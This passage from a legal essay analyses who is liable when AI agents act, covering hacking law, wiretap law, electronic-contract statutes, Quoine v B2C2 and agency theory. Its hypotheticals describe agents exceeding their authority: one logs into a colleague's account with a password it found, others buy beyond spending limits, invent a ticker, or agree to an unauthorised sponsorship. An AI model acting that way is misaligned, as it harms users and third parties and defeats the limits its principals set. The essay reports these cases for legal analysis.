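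The civil liberties groups were mainly concerned about journalists and researchers, who use automated tools to investigate companies that might want to exclude them. One study of discrimination, for example, required software to create fictitious profiles and apply for jobs in large numbers. If a letter from a website were enough to make such work a federal offence, companies could choose who could examine them. The ACLU cites a survey of 167 researchers which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit.

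These are good reasons not to treat the Assistant as a burglar's tool, but they are less helpful in deciding who should be responsible for its choices. The ACLU points out in its brief that most automated research involves nothing a person could not do by hand, and compares it to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. Unlike a tape recorder, however, the Assistant can choose which kettle to buy. The briefs did not need to address this difference because the CFAA concerns who entered a computer, not who made the decisions there, so a ruling on access is a weak precedent for complaints about what an AI agent bought or wrote.

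EFF's further argument, that most Amazon pages are open to everyone, applies to fewer tasks. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a website cannot make access to public pages unauthorised by sending a letter. This protects an AI agent that compares prices, but not one that opens a customer's order history or pays from her account, since both require a password. For those tasks, Perplexity needed the argument that the user was the one accessing the account.

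### Where the traffic runs

The court compared the Assistant with the software in two earlier cases and found that neither matched perfectly. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the decisive fact was that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The cases differ in how closely the provider's own computers were involved.

| Software | How it dealt with the platform | Result under the CFAA |
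|---|---|---|
| BrandTotal's browser extension (2022) | Passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer | A district court found that it did not access Meta's servers |
| Perplexity's Assistant (2026) | Acted in the user's browser on instructions from Perplexity's servers | The user, not Perplexity, probably accessed Amazon |
| Power's website (2016) | Caused messages to go out through Facebook | Power was liable after Facebook withdrew permission. The court assumed that Power had access |
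| An AI agent on its provider's servers | Contacts the website from the provider's own computers | No ruling in these cases |

The last row matters because many AI agents already work this way. Wu gives the example of ChatGPT's agent, which carries out tasks on a virtual computer that OpenAI runs. Suppose two customers ask for the same kettle, one through Comet and the other through an agent like ChatGPT's. The instructions, accounts and purchases are identical, but in the second case the provider's computer requests the page from Amazon, so the provider cannot say that its machines never communicated with Amazon's.

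The provider could still argue that the customer was using a rented computer in place of her own, and that renting out a computer does not make the owner a party to each visit. The rule of lenity would apply as before, and so would the concern about making customers into criminals. The word "whoever" would not help the provider, because a company is a legal person. If a court decided that the provider had entered Amazon's servers, it would have to consider authorisation, and *Power Ventures* would favour Amazon. The tool argument is therefore considerably weaker for an AI agent in the cloud, even though the user's choices are the same.

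The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their AI agents visit. A provider that follows this advice may reduce its legal risk without giving the user any more control over what the agent does. For example, it could make every decision on its own servers and send only the final clicks through the user's browser.

The court left open the question of the provider's control, which could lead to a better test. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will look more closely at how providers assist their users, and that a provider that crosses some undefined line will become the legally relevant actor. He expects inconsistent judgments and high legal costs. He mentions a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying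 scarce tickets. Goldman's reading of the unclear facts is that the brokers ran the software, but RMG helped by relaying their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG.

Wu would ask on whose behalf the AI agent was acting, regardless of the software's location. A provider would be presumed to have the same right to access a website as its user, unless the website could show that a particular visit served the provider's own ends. Wu cites *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018) in support. Rimini, which provided technical support to Oracle's customers, downloaded Oracle's materials for them with automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer access statute, because Rimini was entitled to take the materials and Oracle had forbidden only the method.

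This test treats the two kettle buyers alike. It also explains *Power Ventures* fairly well, since Power was advertising itself, though the Ninth Circuit gave a different reason, that Facebook had withdrawn its permission. The test is harder to apply when a visit serves both the user and the provider, as when the shopping agent buys the user's kettle from a retailer that pays the provider a commission. Wu accepts that the website's operator never sees the user's instruction, and expects the operator to find the evidence in its own traffic records and through the disclosure of documents in court.

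### What users may inherit

If the provider did not access Amazon, Amazon can pursue only the customer. Mike Masnick of Techdirt has warned, HaystackID reports, that frustrated platforms may pursue users, as the record industry once pursued people who shared music.

Most customers face a risk under contract law rather than hacking law. A customer with a valid password may enter her own account, and in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court declined to treat employees as criminals for entering a system they are allowed to use, even if they do so for a purpose their employer forbids. Using a prohibited browser looks like a similar breach of the rules. However, Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of people who direct AI agents in ways that violate those terms. Wu saw nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had done this to anyone using the Assistant.

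He also notes that Amazon runs an AI agent, "Buy for Me", which buys goods from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. A rule that made a provider liable whenever a website objected would therefore expose Amazon to liability too. A retailer may also prefer suing a competitor to suing its own customers.

The tool view is harder on users when an AI agent does something they did not choose. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent in her browser to find out how her team usually books flights. The agent finds a colleague's password in a shared document and logs in to his airline account. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the agent cannot be the one who accessed the account, because it is a tool, and neither can the provider, because its servers never contacted the airline. The access is therefore attributed to the employee, who had no right to enter her colleague's account.

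But the CFAA requires intentional access, and the employee did not know that the login would happen. She may have a complete defence. If so, nobody has broken the statute, although a person who did the same thing deliberately might have committed a crime. The court did not need to answer Hinderaker's question about intent for a customer who wanted her own account opened, but a court could not avoid it here. It could look for intent in the provider's design or in the employee's broad instruction, but neither is an intention to enter this account.

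### An extension or a third party in wiretap law

Whether software counts as the user's tool also matters under California's wiretap law, but there it depends on different facts. Section 631(a) of the California Invasion of Privacy Act restricts eavesdropping on other people's communications, and a party to a conversation does not eavesdrop on it. When a business uses a vendor's software to record or analyse its conversations with customers, courts must therefore decide whether the vendor is an extension of the business or a third party listening in.

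In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court in California treated a software vendor as an extension of the business using its software because the vendor did not use the recorded data for any purpose of its own. The software was in effect the business's tape recorder. On this approach, a vendor becomes a third party when it uses the recorded data for its own purposes.

In *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025), the court applied a stricter test to AI software that businesses used for customer service calls. Under this "capability test", a vendor is a third party if it can use the communications for its own purposes, whether or not it has done so. Wu, writing after the Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling, describes the courts as still divided over the two tests, though they agree that they must classify vendors as either extensions or third parties.

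The choice between the two tests could decide a claim against the provider of an AI agent. Suppose an airline uses a rented AI agent to answer calls, and a passenger says he needs to change his flight because he is having chemotherapy. The provider stores the call on its servers, and its terms allow it to train its models on the recording. If it uses the recording only to rebook him, it has a good argument under *Graham* that it is part of the airline's own equipment. Under the capability test, the passenger can point to the terms even if the provider never trains on the call. A provider that wants to be treated as an extension of the airline would be wise to give up that right in its contract and make the recordings technically unavailable to its developers, since a promise alone may not remove the capability.

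In the Amazon case, sending screenshots to Perplexity's servers did not affect the question of access, but a similar transfer would be the starting point for dispute in a wiretap claim. If a Comet user asked the Assistant to negotiate a refund in a seller's chat window, her browser would contact the seller and she would be a party to the conversation, but the screenshots could send the seller's replies to Perplexity. If the statute covered such a chat, a court applying the capability test would ask what Perplexity could do with those replies, and how the browser had fetched them would not answer that question.

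## The AI agent as an electronic agent in contract law

The Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's Assistant as a tool when deciding who had entered Amazon's servers. Contract law determines whether a customer must pay for what such software orders. US legislatures answered much of that question about 25 years earlier, with far simpler programs in mind. Their statutes call the software an "electronic agent" but treat it as a tool of the person who uses it.

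### Contracts that nobody reviewed

A contract usually forms when one person makes an offer and another accepts it. Suppose a hotel's booking system offers a room at a price its software has just calculated, and a traveller's AI agent accepts while she is asleep. Nobody on either side has considered that room at that price, so either side might later deny there was a contract. Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, asks who consents to such a contract and whose intention it involves. The Uniform Law Conference of Canada and other bodies considered the problem in the late 1990s.

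Courts have often found the necessary consent in the decision to put a machine into service. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment on automated trading, discusses two English examples. In 1971 Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and that a customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the High Court considered software that sold insurance. A broker typed in a customer's details, and the software calculated a price, decided whether the risk was acceptable and issued the policy. The policy bound the insurer even if none of its staff yet knew about it, because the insurer had set the criteria and had invited brokers to use the software.

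### When software can form a contract

In the United States, the main source of rules is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute for the states drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The law firm Proskauer reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer their agreement from the circumstances. Its main purpose is to stop people from rejecting a contract merely because it is electronic, and according to its introduction, it is not a general contracting statute.

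UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action, or to respond to electronic records or performances, without review by an individual. In one of the Commissioners' simple examples, an online bookshop's website takes and confirms an order. In another, a car maker's computer orders parts when its stock data fall within preset limits, and the supplier's computer accepts.

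An AI agent that buys a kettle on its own easily fits the definition of an electronic agent, because the test is whether a person reviews the action, not how the software works. Proskauer says AI agents "arguably" qualify. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* treats it as well settled that such software can form contracts for its users. If the AI agent shows the user the kettle and waits for her approval, she has reviewed the purchase herself, and her side of it differs little from ordinary online shopping.

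Section 14 of UETA provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract, even if no individual knew what the software did or read the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, for example when the person does something that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will make the software complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. Massachusetts's version of the section, *Automated transactions; contracts*, is almost identical.

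Both rules provide only that a contract "may" form. They remove the objection that no human intended to agree at the moment of agreement, but leave other objections open. If UETA had governed the Davos deal, Heyneman could not have escaped it just because he was asleep. He could still have argued that the messages were too vague to amount to an agreement, or that he had never authorised a sponsorship, which is a question for the law of agency.

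In their comment on section 14, the Commissioners explain that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This reasoning fits the car maker, which sets its own ordering limits and then runs the system. Proskauer points out that with an AI agent, the developer programs it and the customer uses it, and they may not want the same thing, as with the shopping agent that favours its developer's commercial partners. Proskauer doubts that such a small conflict would move liability from the user to the developer, but expects harder questions as the conflict grows.

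### Whose act it was

Section 9 of UETA deals with attribution. An electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and anyone who needs to prove this can do so in any manner. The Commissioners' comments give three examples of purchase orders that count as a person's act:

- the person types her name in an email order
- her employee, who has authority to do so, types it for her
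- her computer, which she has programmed to reorder stock, sends an order that includes her name

The comments describe the electronic agent in the third example as "the tool" of the person. They explain that section 9 ensures that a record belongs to "the person operating or programing the machine" and not to the machine. When a shop programs its own stock system, the operator and the programmer are the same person. With a rented AI agent, the user operates the software and the provider has programmed it, so the phrase could mean either. The act's introduction states more clearly that the actions of such machines "will bind the user of the machine". This is also the more natural result, since a shopping agent buys goods for the user, not the provider.

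A user's instructions to an AI agent can be hard to prove. Under UETA, a party can use a security procedure, such as a password, to show where an order came from. If the traveller's AI agent logs in with her password, the hotel can use the login to show that the booking came through her account and not from a hacker, but not to show what she asked the software to do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends that companies keep logs of what an AI agent did and why, partly because the logs could help to prove that the user authorised it to act.

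The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts that electronic agents make, but only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", as Proskauer quotes it. The condition includes no test for attribution, so a court has to find one in the parties' terms or in general contract law. This requirement is most likely to matter in New York, whose statute on electronic signatures does not mention electronic agents. In other states, UETA generally takes precedence over E-SIGN. A New York judge applying the federal condition could still look to UETA and its comments to decide whether a purchase was the user's act.

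### Mistakes by people and mistakes by software

Proskauer imagines four ways in which an AI agent might buy the wrong thing:

- A user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food, and the software orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians.
- A user asks for shares in a company that is not listed. The software invents a ticker symbol and buys shares in the company that really uses it.
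- A user sets a limit of $100 for running shoes, and the software buys a pair from the UK for £250.
- A user wants a hotel for a conference in lower Manhattan but mentions only New York City, and the software picks a cheaper one in Queens.

Section 10 of UETA, which covers errors, gives these users little protection. If both parties agreed on a security procedure that would have caught an error and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of the error. Section 10 also protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that has no confirmation page. She can withdraw if she promptly tells the seller, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods and has not benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms.

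The Future of Privacy Forum reads the second rule broadly, suggesting that individuals may avoid transactions that an AI agent enters into for them if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The Commissioners' comments limit the rule to human errors, so they do not support this reading where the software made the mistake. They classify an electronic agent's error as a "system error", which the parties must resolve through an agreed security procedure or the general law of mistake. The rule also applies only to someone dealing with another person's electronic agent, and each user in Proskauer's examples was relying on her own.

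In practice, the rule is more useful to people who deal with somebody else's AI agent. If the Swiss businessman had mistyped a figure while negotiating with Heyneman's software, he might have been able to use the rule to withdraw. Heyneman could not have used it if the software had entered the wrong figure.

Confirmation prompts and spending limits still help, because they catch mistakes before they lead to disputes. The Future of Privacy Forum lists both among the precautions companies already take. But Proskauer warns that people used to their software may approve purchases without checking them. A user who approved an order for 101 packs of dog food would also find it harder to blame the software.

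Virginia has a more generous rule, but it is in a separate statute on transactions in computer information, such as software licences. *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), a section of the Code of Virginia, allows a court to grant "appropriate relief" if two electronic agents formed a contract because of "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". The section does not define an electronic mistake. Inventing a ticker symbol seems to be one, but the statute does not cover purchases of shares or dog food. The rule would be more relevant if an AI agent negotiated with a supplier's software for access to a database and took out a ten-year subscription instead of a ten-day one. The section does not provide the same relief when an electronic agent deals with a person, so the subscriber might not get it if the agent had negotiated with a sales representative.

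The Virginia section also excludes from the contract any term that a person proposes to an electronic agent if she had reason to know that the software could not react to it. For example, a customer who types "only if you deliver by Friday" into the address box of an order form does not make Friday delivery part of the contract. An AI agent differs from the software the drafters had in mind because it can read the sentence and reply. A company's contracts made through an AI agent may therefore include terms that would have been excluded from sales through its older website.

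### What the drafters expected of later software

The Commissioners did consider more capable programs. In their comment on the definition of an electronic agent, they wrote that people are responsible for their tools because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". They acknowledged that UETA assumes software can act only within its preset programming, but that developments in artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", perhaps within the statute's useful life. The comment quotes a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison on computers that could learn from experience, change their own instructions and devise new ones. If such agents were developed, courts could interpret the definition "accordingly".

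A court might read the definition widely, so that autonomous software remains an electronic agent and its contracts remain valid. Or it might conclude that the reason for holding the user responsible no longer applies to software that devises its own instructions. The first reading fits the text better, because the comment refers to interpreting the definition to recognise new capabilities, and the act exists to uphold electronic contracts. But it would settle only whether a contract can form. A user who wanted to escape an extraordinary term would still have to rely on the law of mistake.

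### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore case tested that law on software that did exactly what its programmers had told it to do. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, an English company, traded on it through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The dispute arose from a chain of events in April 2017:

1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make related changes to its own trading program, which usually placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
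2. By 19 April few orders remained. The exchange's software calculated that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few to read, it used a fallback that Boonen had written into it, 10 bitcoin for each ether.
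4. The exchange matched the two sides in 13 trades, at 10 bitcoin or a fraction less.

The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, so the customers paid roughly 250 times that. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's term that filled orders were irreversible, and Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake.

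In Singapore, a mistake by only one party can undo a contract in two ways. At common law, the contract is void if the mistake concerned a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of it. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, it is enough that the other party ought to have known of the mistake, provided that party also behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what B2C2 knew when the contracts formed, and nobody at B2C2 knew then that it was trading.

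The Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge instead, because the software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Every price it quoted could therefore be traced to a choice Boonen had made. The judges asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from such a mistake. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. Otherwise, a trader could discover an error, leave the software running and claim he had not known about the error when he wrote the program.

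The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had already lowered the price from a very high number to 50 bitcoin, and then to 10. He did not know about Quoine's fault and had not thought about customers who traded with borrowed money. The appeal judges held, by four to one, that the contracts stood and that Quoine had broken its own terms by reversing the trades.

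The majority also reasoned that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would keep working, and a mistaken assumption about the circumstances does not make a contract void at common law. The customers were not mistaken about the price as a term of the contract, since both programs had arrived at it as designed.

Jonathan Mance dissented. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he did not think traders had accepted the risk of every malfunction. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought, knowing the circumstances at the time. The answer was easy to find, because Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody had yet relied on the trades, so Mance would have let Quoine undo them. The majority considered his test artificial, because it meant imagining a human looking over the deal when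 both sides had agreed to trade without one. The two sides could have bargained for a right to review trades but had not.

### When nobody wrote the term

The majority confined its test to deterministic programs. The trial judge had already suggested that the law would need to develop for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The difficulty with an AI agent is more practical. Boonen could explain in court the number 10 he had typed into the program, but nobody typed 24,000 Swiss francs into Heyneman's AI agent. The model's developer had trained it on a vast amount of text, the provider had presumably given it general instructions, and Heyneman had asked for a speaking slot. A court could question all of them and still not learn why the software agreed to that sum.

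It is also unclear whose knowledge would count. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so his knowledge was the company's own. The people who program a rented AI agent work for its provider, not its user. Suppose an airline's website offers a £400 seat for £4 by mistake, and a traveller's AI agent buys it while she is asleep. An engineer at the provider may know that the software tends to buy whatever is cheapest, including obvious errors. It would be odd to treat the traveller as if she knew this too. But if the court considered only the traveller's knowledge, hardly any purchase by an AI agent would involve knowledge of a mistake.

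Parts of the majority's approach would still work. If the traveller had told her AI agent to look for fares that airlines had mispriced, her instruction would show that she meant to profit from mistakes, as Quoine alleged Boonen's fallback price did. Letting the software buy ten more seats after she saw the £4 seat in her inbox would show the same intent. An ordinary request for a cheap flight does not show that she knew of a mistake or meant to profit from one.

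Many AI agents also write out their reasoning as they work, leaving evidence that B2C2's software did not. The log might record that £4 is probably an error and that the seat may sell out soon. Although this looks very much like knowledge, the *Quoine* test is about what people knew, and perhaps nobody read the log. Treating the entry as the traveller's own knowledge would go further than the majority did.

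Mance's test avoids most of these difficulties. A court can decide what a reasonable traveller would have made of a £4 seat without finding the programmer or interpreting the log. The disadvantage is that an airline could challenge any unusually good bargain afterwards, and judges would have to decide which bargains were too good.

The case is less helpful to a user whose own software surprises her. The majority thought that traders accept what their algorithms do, at least within the programmed parameters. B2C2's software had clear parameters, but an AI agent with an open-ended goal may have none, apart from any spending limit or list of approved shops. A court could take this to mean that the user accepted almost anything, or that she never accepted the outcome in question, and *Quoine* does not settle which.

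### The UNCITRAL rule on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, as under UETA, a contract does not fail merely because no person reviewed it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, perhaps by accepting a trading platform's rules, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise the Model Law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

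The guide to the model law describes this person as the one with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known what the software was doing. In the case of the hotel room, most of these factors point to the traveller, although the provider controls many of the settings. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind, and one suggestion was to examine how the system was designed and put into operation, but it decided to leave the matter to judges.

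Article 8, on unexpected actions, is optional, so a country can enact the rest of the model law without it. It applies when an automated system's action counts as one party's act. The other party may not rely on that action if two conditions are met:

- the first party could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it

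According to the guide, an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action in advance. Article 8 covers surprising results from software that works as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders. A successful party might escape the whole contract or only a particular term. The parties can agree to exclude the article.

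If a country applied Article 8 to Proskauer's four purchases, the likely results would be as follows.

| Purchase | Could the user reasonably have expected it? | Would the seller have reason to know that she did not? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 two-packs of dog food | No | Possibly, if the order came from a private address | The user has an arguable case |
| Shares in the wrong company | Probably not | No, since the order looks like any other | The user keeps the shares |
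| Shoes for £250 | No, given her limit | Not unless the order showed the limit | The user must pay |
| A hotel in Queens | Yes, since she did not specify an area | No | The user must pay |

The second condition decides three of the four cases, because the seller sees a normal order and has no reason to question it. Heyneman would probably face the same obstacle. If the messages looked as though Heyneman had written them, the businessman had no reason to think that the sponsorship would surprise him.

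The first condition may become harder to satisfy as more people hear about AI agents that invent facts or ignore limits, because it becomes easier to argue that a user should have expected such errors. A provider's standard warning that its software can make mistakes would strengthen that argument. The guide allows a court to consider information the user received about the system, but recognizes that she might not have readily understood it. A general warning should therefore carry little weight against a user who had set a clear limit.

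*Quoine* might well have been decided differently under Article 8. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and the article does not require a mistake about a term or unconscionable conduct by the other side. But B2C2 could have argued that no person there knew about the trades as they happened. The article does not make clear whether a reasonable person "in the same situation", as the guide puts it, would have been monitoring them. B2C2 could also have argued that the exchange's term on irreversible orders excluded the article.

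### Strict attribution or relief for the user

Under strict attribution, the user is bound by whatever her AI agent agrees to. The main argument for this is that the seller cannot see her instructions. A hotel that receives a booking for Queens does not know that the guest wanted Manhattan, and it may turn other guests away while it holds the room. The user also chose to rely on the software and benefits when it works. Unlike the hotel, she can set a spending limit or ask to approve each purchase.

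Relief would also be easy to abuse. A user who could cancel any purchase she had not expected could keep the ones she liked and cancel the rest. If a hotel cut its prices the week after she booked, she could claim that the AI agent had misunderstood her. The seller could not easily disprove this, because the user and the provider hold the instructions and the logs. Sellers might charge more for orders from AI agents or refuse them.

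Strict attribution is harder to justify when the seller knows something has gone wrong. It would let a shop ship 101 packs of dog food to a flat and keep the money. Worse, it would reward sellers who write their pages to confuse AI agents into buying more. The user may be unable to prevent this, because she cannot inspect the model and has no say in its standing instructions.

Article 8 is a sensible compromise, because it takes the bargain away only from a party who had reason to know it was a mistake. An honest hotel can keep its booking, and the dog food seller has a reason to check before shipping. Virginia's rule would let a court do the same or go further, but both sides would find the outcome hard to predict. The *Quoine* majority's test is more predictable, at least for deterministic programs, but it protects almost any seller whose staff were not paying attention.

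The compromise would work in more cases if sellers had better information. The Future of Privacy Forum describes technical protocols through which an AI agent can tell a shop the limits of what its user has authorised. If the order for running shoes had included the user's limit of $100, a shop that charged £250 would have had reason to know that she did not expect it. Users may hesitate to disclose their limits, because a shop that knows a user's limit is $100 has little reason to offer her the shoes for $80.

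The discussion so far covers only the user and the seller, and it may be that neither is at fault. A traveller who has to pay for the room in Queens might try to recover the money from the company that supplied the AI agent. Proskauer expects courts to look first at that company's terms of service, and notes that the terms for early products of this kind disclaimed responsibility for what the software did. Some also required users to cover the company's losses from claims over use of the software. A court might refuse to enforce such terms, for example if they were unconscionable or too well hidden.

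Businesses that trade with each other regularly can settle many of these questions in advance. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are drafting model terms for them because legislation is likely to take time. The institute's version is called the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. Companies could put the terms in a framework contract or in the rules of an online marketplace. A car maker and its supplier might agree, for example, that a person must approve any order above a certain size. A traveller whose AI agent compares forty hotels has no such contract with any of them and depends on the general law.

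## The AI agent as a legal agent

UETA holds a user to what her software orders because it treats the software as her tool, whereas agency law would treat the AI agent as her representative. The difference matters when an AI agent does something its user did not ask for. A tool has no authority to exceed, so whatever it does counts as the user's act, subject to the law of mistake. But a representative can bind her only within the limits of its authority, and Heyneman's best defence to the Davos sponsorship is that the AI agent exceeded its authority.

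### What agency law requires

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, agency requires consent by both sides, control by the principal and loyalty from the agent. It is a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests first. An agent may act only within their authority and must follow the principal's lawful instructions.

Either the principal or the agent can be a company. The law professor DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that even a child can act as an agent and bind an adult to a contract that would not bind the child.

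Agency requires that the principal have the right to control the agent. In one of DeMott's examples, *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a woman sued over an internet posting that accused her of owning paintings looted in the Second World War. She also sued a sponsor that had given the website's operator $8,000. The sponsor hoped to benefit from the operator's work, but it was not his principal and was not liable for what he did, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what he published.

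### When the principal is responsible

Agency law can make a principal responsible for an agent's acts in four main ways.

| Rule | When it applies | Example with a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do the act | An employer tells her assistant to book a flight, and he books it |
| Apparent authority | A third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, because of something the principal has said or done | She makes him travel manager but privately forbids business class. He books it anyway, and the airline can charge her |
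| Ratification | The agent had no authority, but the principal later approves the act | He books a hotel without asking, and she decides to keep the room |
| Employer's liability | An employee commits a tort, such as careless driving, within the scope of his work | He injures a cyclist while driving to collect her visa |

DeMott illustrates the limits of apparent authority with a case of fraud. Albert Arillotta bought old railway cars by email for scrap, and his cheque for more than $115,000 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had given Arillotta an email address. In 2006 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that the address did not show he had authority to make such a purchase, because otherwise a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president.

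She contrasts this with a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's record company hired singers to perform alongside their own recordings. The company had privately told its agent to make their pay depend on the revenue from each recital, but he promised them unconditional fees, which were normal in the music business. His promise bound the company because the singers had no reason to suspect the restriction.

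An AI agent that writes from a company's email address resembles Arillotta, since the address does not show what the agent may buy. A hotel that puts an AI agent in charge of group bookings is closer to Edison's company. If the hotel privately caps discounts at 10 per cent and the AI agent offers 15, a customer who thinks 15 per cent is an ordinary discount should be able to hold the hotel to the offer.

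Apparent authority fits the Davos case less well, because if the Swiss businessman thought he was writing to Heyneman himself, he had no belief about anyone's authority. He might instead rely on a separate rule in the Restatement, which protects a person who acts to his detriment on a belief that someone else carelessly caused.

Actual authority is also difficult to apply, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. A court could ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same instruction. That assistant would hardly have thought a request for a speaking slot covered 24,000 Swiss francs. Better records of authorisation would help in closer cases. The Regulatory Review describes a 2026 bill by US Senator Mark Warner that would require consumer AI agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorisation.

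Ratification ordinarily requires the principal to know the important facts and accept the whole transaction. Heyneman paid only a fraction of the agreed sponsorship, which looks more like a new bargain than approval of the old one. A traveller who learns that her AI agent has booked the wrong hotel, and stays there anyway, would find it harder to deny approving the booking.

### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

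Under the Restatement's official comments, a legal agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, quote the conclusion that this rules out "an inanimate object or a nonhuman animal". In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an owner trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop on credit. The owner must pay for the beer, but the dog is his instrument, not his agent. DeMott puts computer programs in the same class as typewriters and fax machines.

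Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that software could still be a legal agent because an agent does not need full legal capacity. Their example is a child, who can bind an adult without being able to bind herself. Seng and Tan reply that even a child must understand enough to consent to the role and carry it out. They add that the software of their day had no real autonomy and could not deal with novel tasks. That description fits current AI agents poorly, because they plan their own steps.

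Seng and Tan's better argument concerns agents who exceed their authority. A human agent implicitly promises the third party that he has authority, and the third party can sue him if he does not. Software cannot make that promise. If the user has to pay in its place, she becomes both principal and agent, and if the developer has to pay, the developer in effect becomes the agent.

This is a serious problem for applying agency law's limits on authority to AI agents. If a human assistant had agreed to the Davos sponsorship without authority, the businessman could have sued the assistant. An AI agent cannot be sued, so if a court released Heyneman because his agent lacked authority, the businessman would bear the loss unless he had a claim against the provider.

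Seng and Tan therefore prefer to treat the user as acting through the software, as she would through any other instrument. If the software injures someone, they would ask whether she took reasonable care in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring it.

### Proposals to use agency law anyway

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that a company might avoid liability under those rules by leaving the act to software, which has no intentions in the human sense. They see the software as a technology that some people use with effects on others. They would hold its users and makers responsible, rather than the software itself, and judge them by objective standards, usually reasonable care. Where a rule requires intention, they would have courts presume that the software intended the reasonable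 and foreseeable consequences of what it did.

They take from agency law the idea that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a human adviser would owe a client the highest standard of care, a company that gives the same advice through software should owe it too.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of intention mainly to protect human liberty. For example, the US Supreme Court has held that a person is guilty of making online threats only if he understood that his words could frighten someone, because a stricter rule might deter lawful speech. This reason doesn't apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and no fear that would deter it from speaking.

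The people who make and use software can be deterred, however. Under this proposal, a company could be liable for carelessly designing an AI agent even when a person who did what the agent did would be liable only if he acted knowingly. Ayres and Balkin reduce this difficulty for individual users. They would apply the ordinary rules of defamation to someone who publishes a chatbot's false accusation, because she has intentions of her own, and would add some duties to check what the software wrote.

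In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay reject the view, which they attribute to Ayres and Balkin among others, that AI systems cannot have intentions because they have no mental states. They argue that courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said it was a joke, but he had to go through with the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict companies of crimes, although companies have no minds.

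Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They call AI systems "non-personal agents" and attribute their conduct to identifiable human principals. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Gervais and Nay separate status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (who is responsible for what it does) and governance (which covers regulation and insurance). The possible principals include developers, deployers, integrators and users. Calling the software a non-personal agent does not by itself determine which of them is responsible. In the Davos case, Heyneman and the provider would each argue that the other is responsible.

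In practice the two proposals are similar. Both put responsibility on people and companies, who could not escape it by arguing that nobody intended the particular act.

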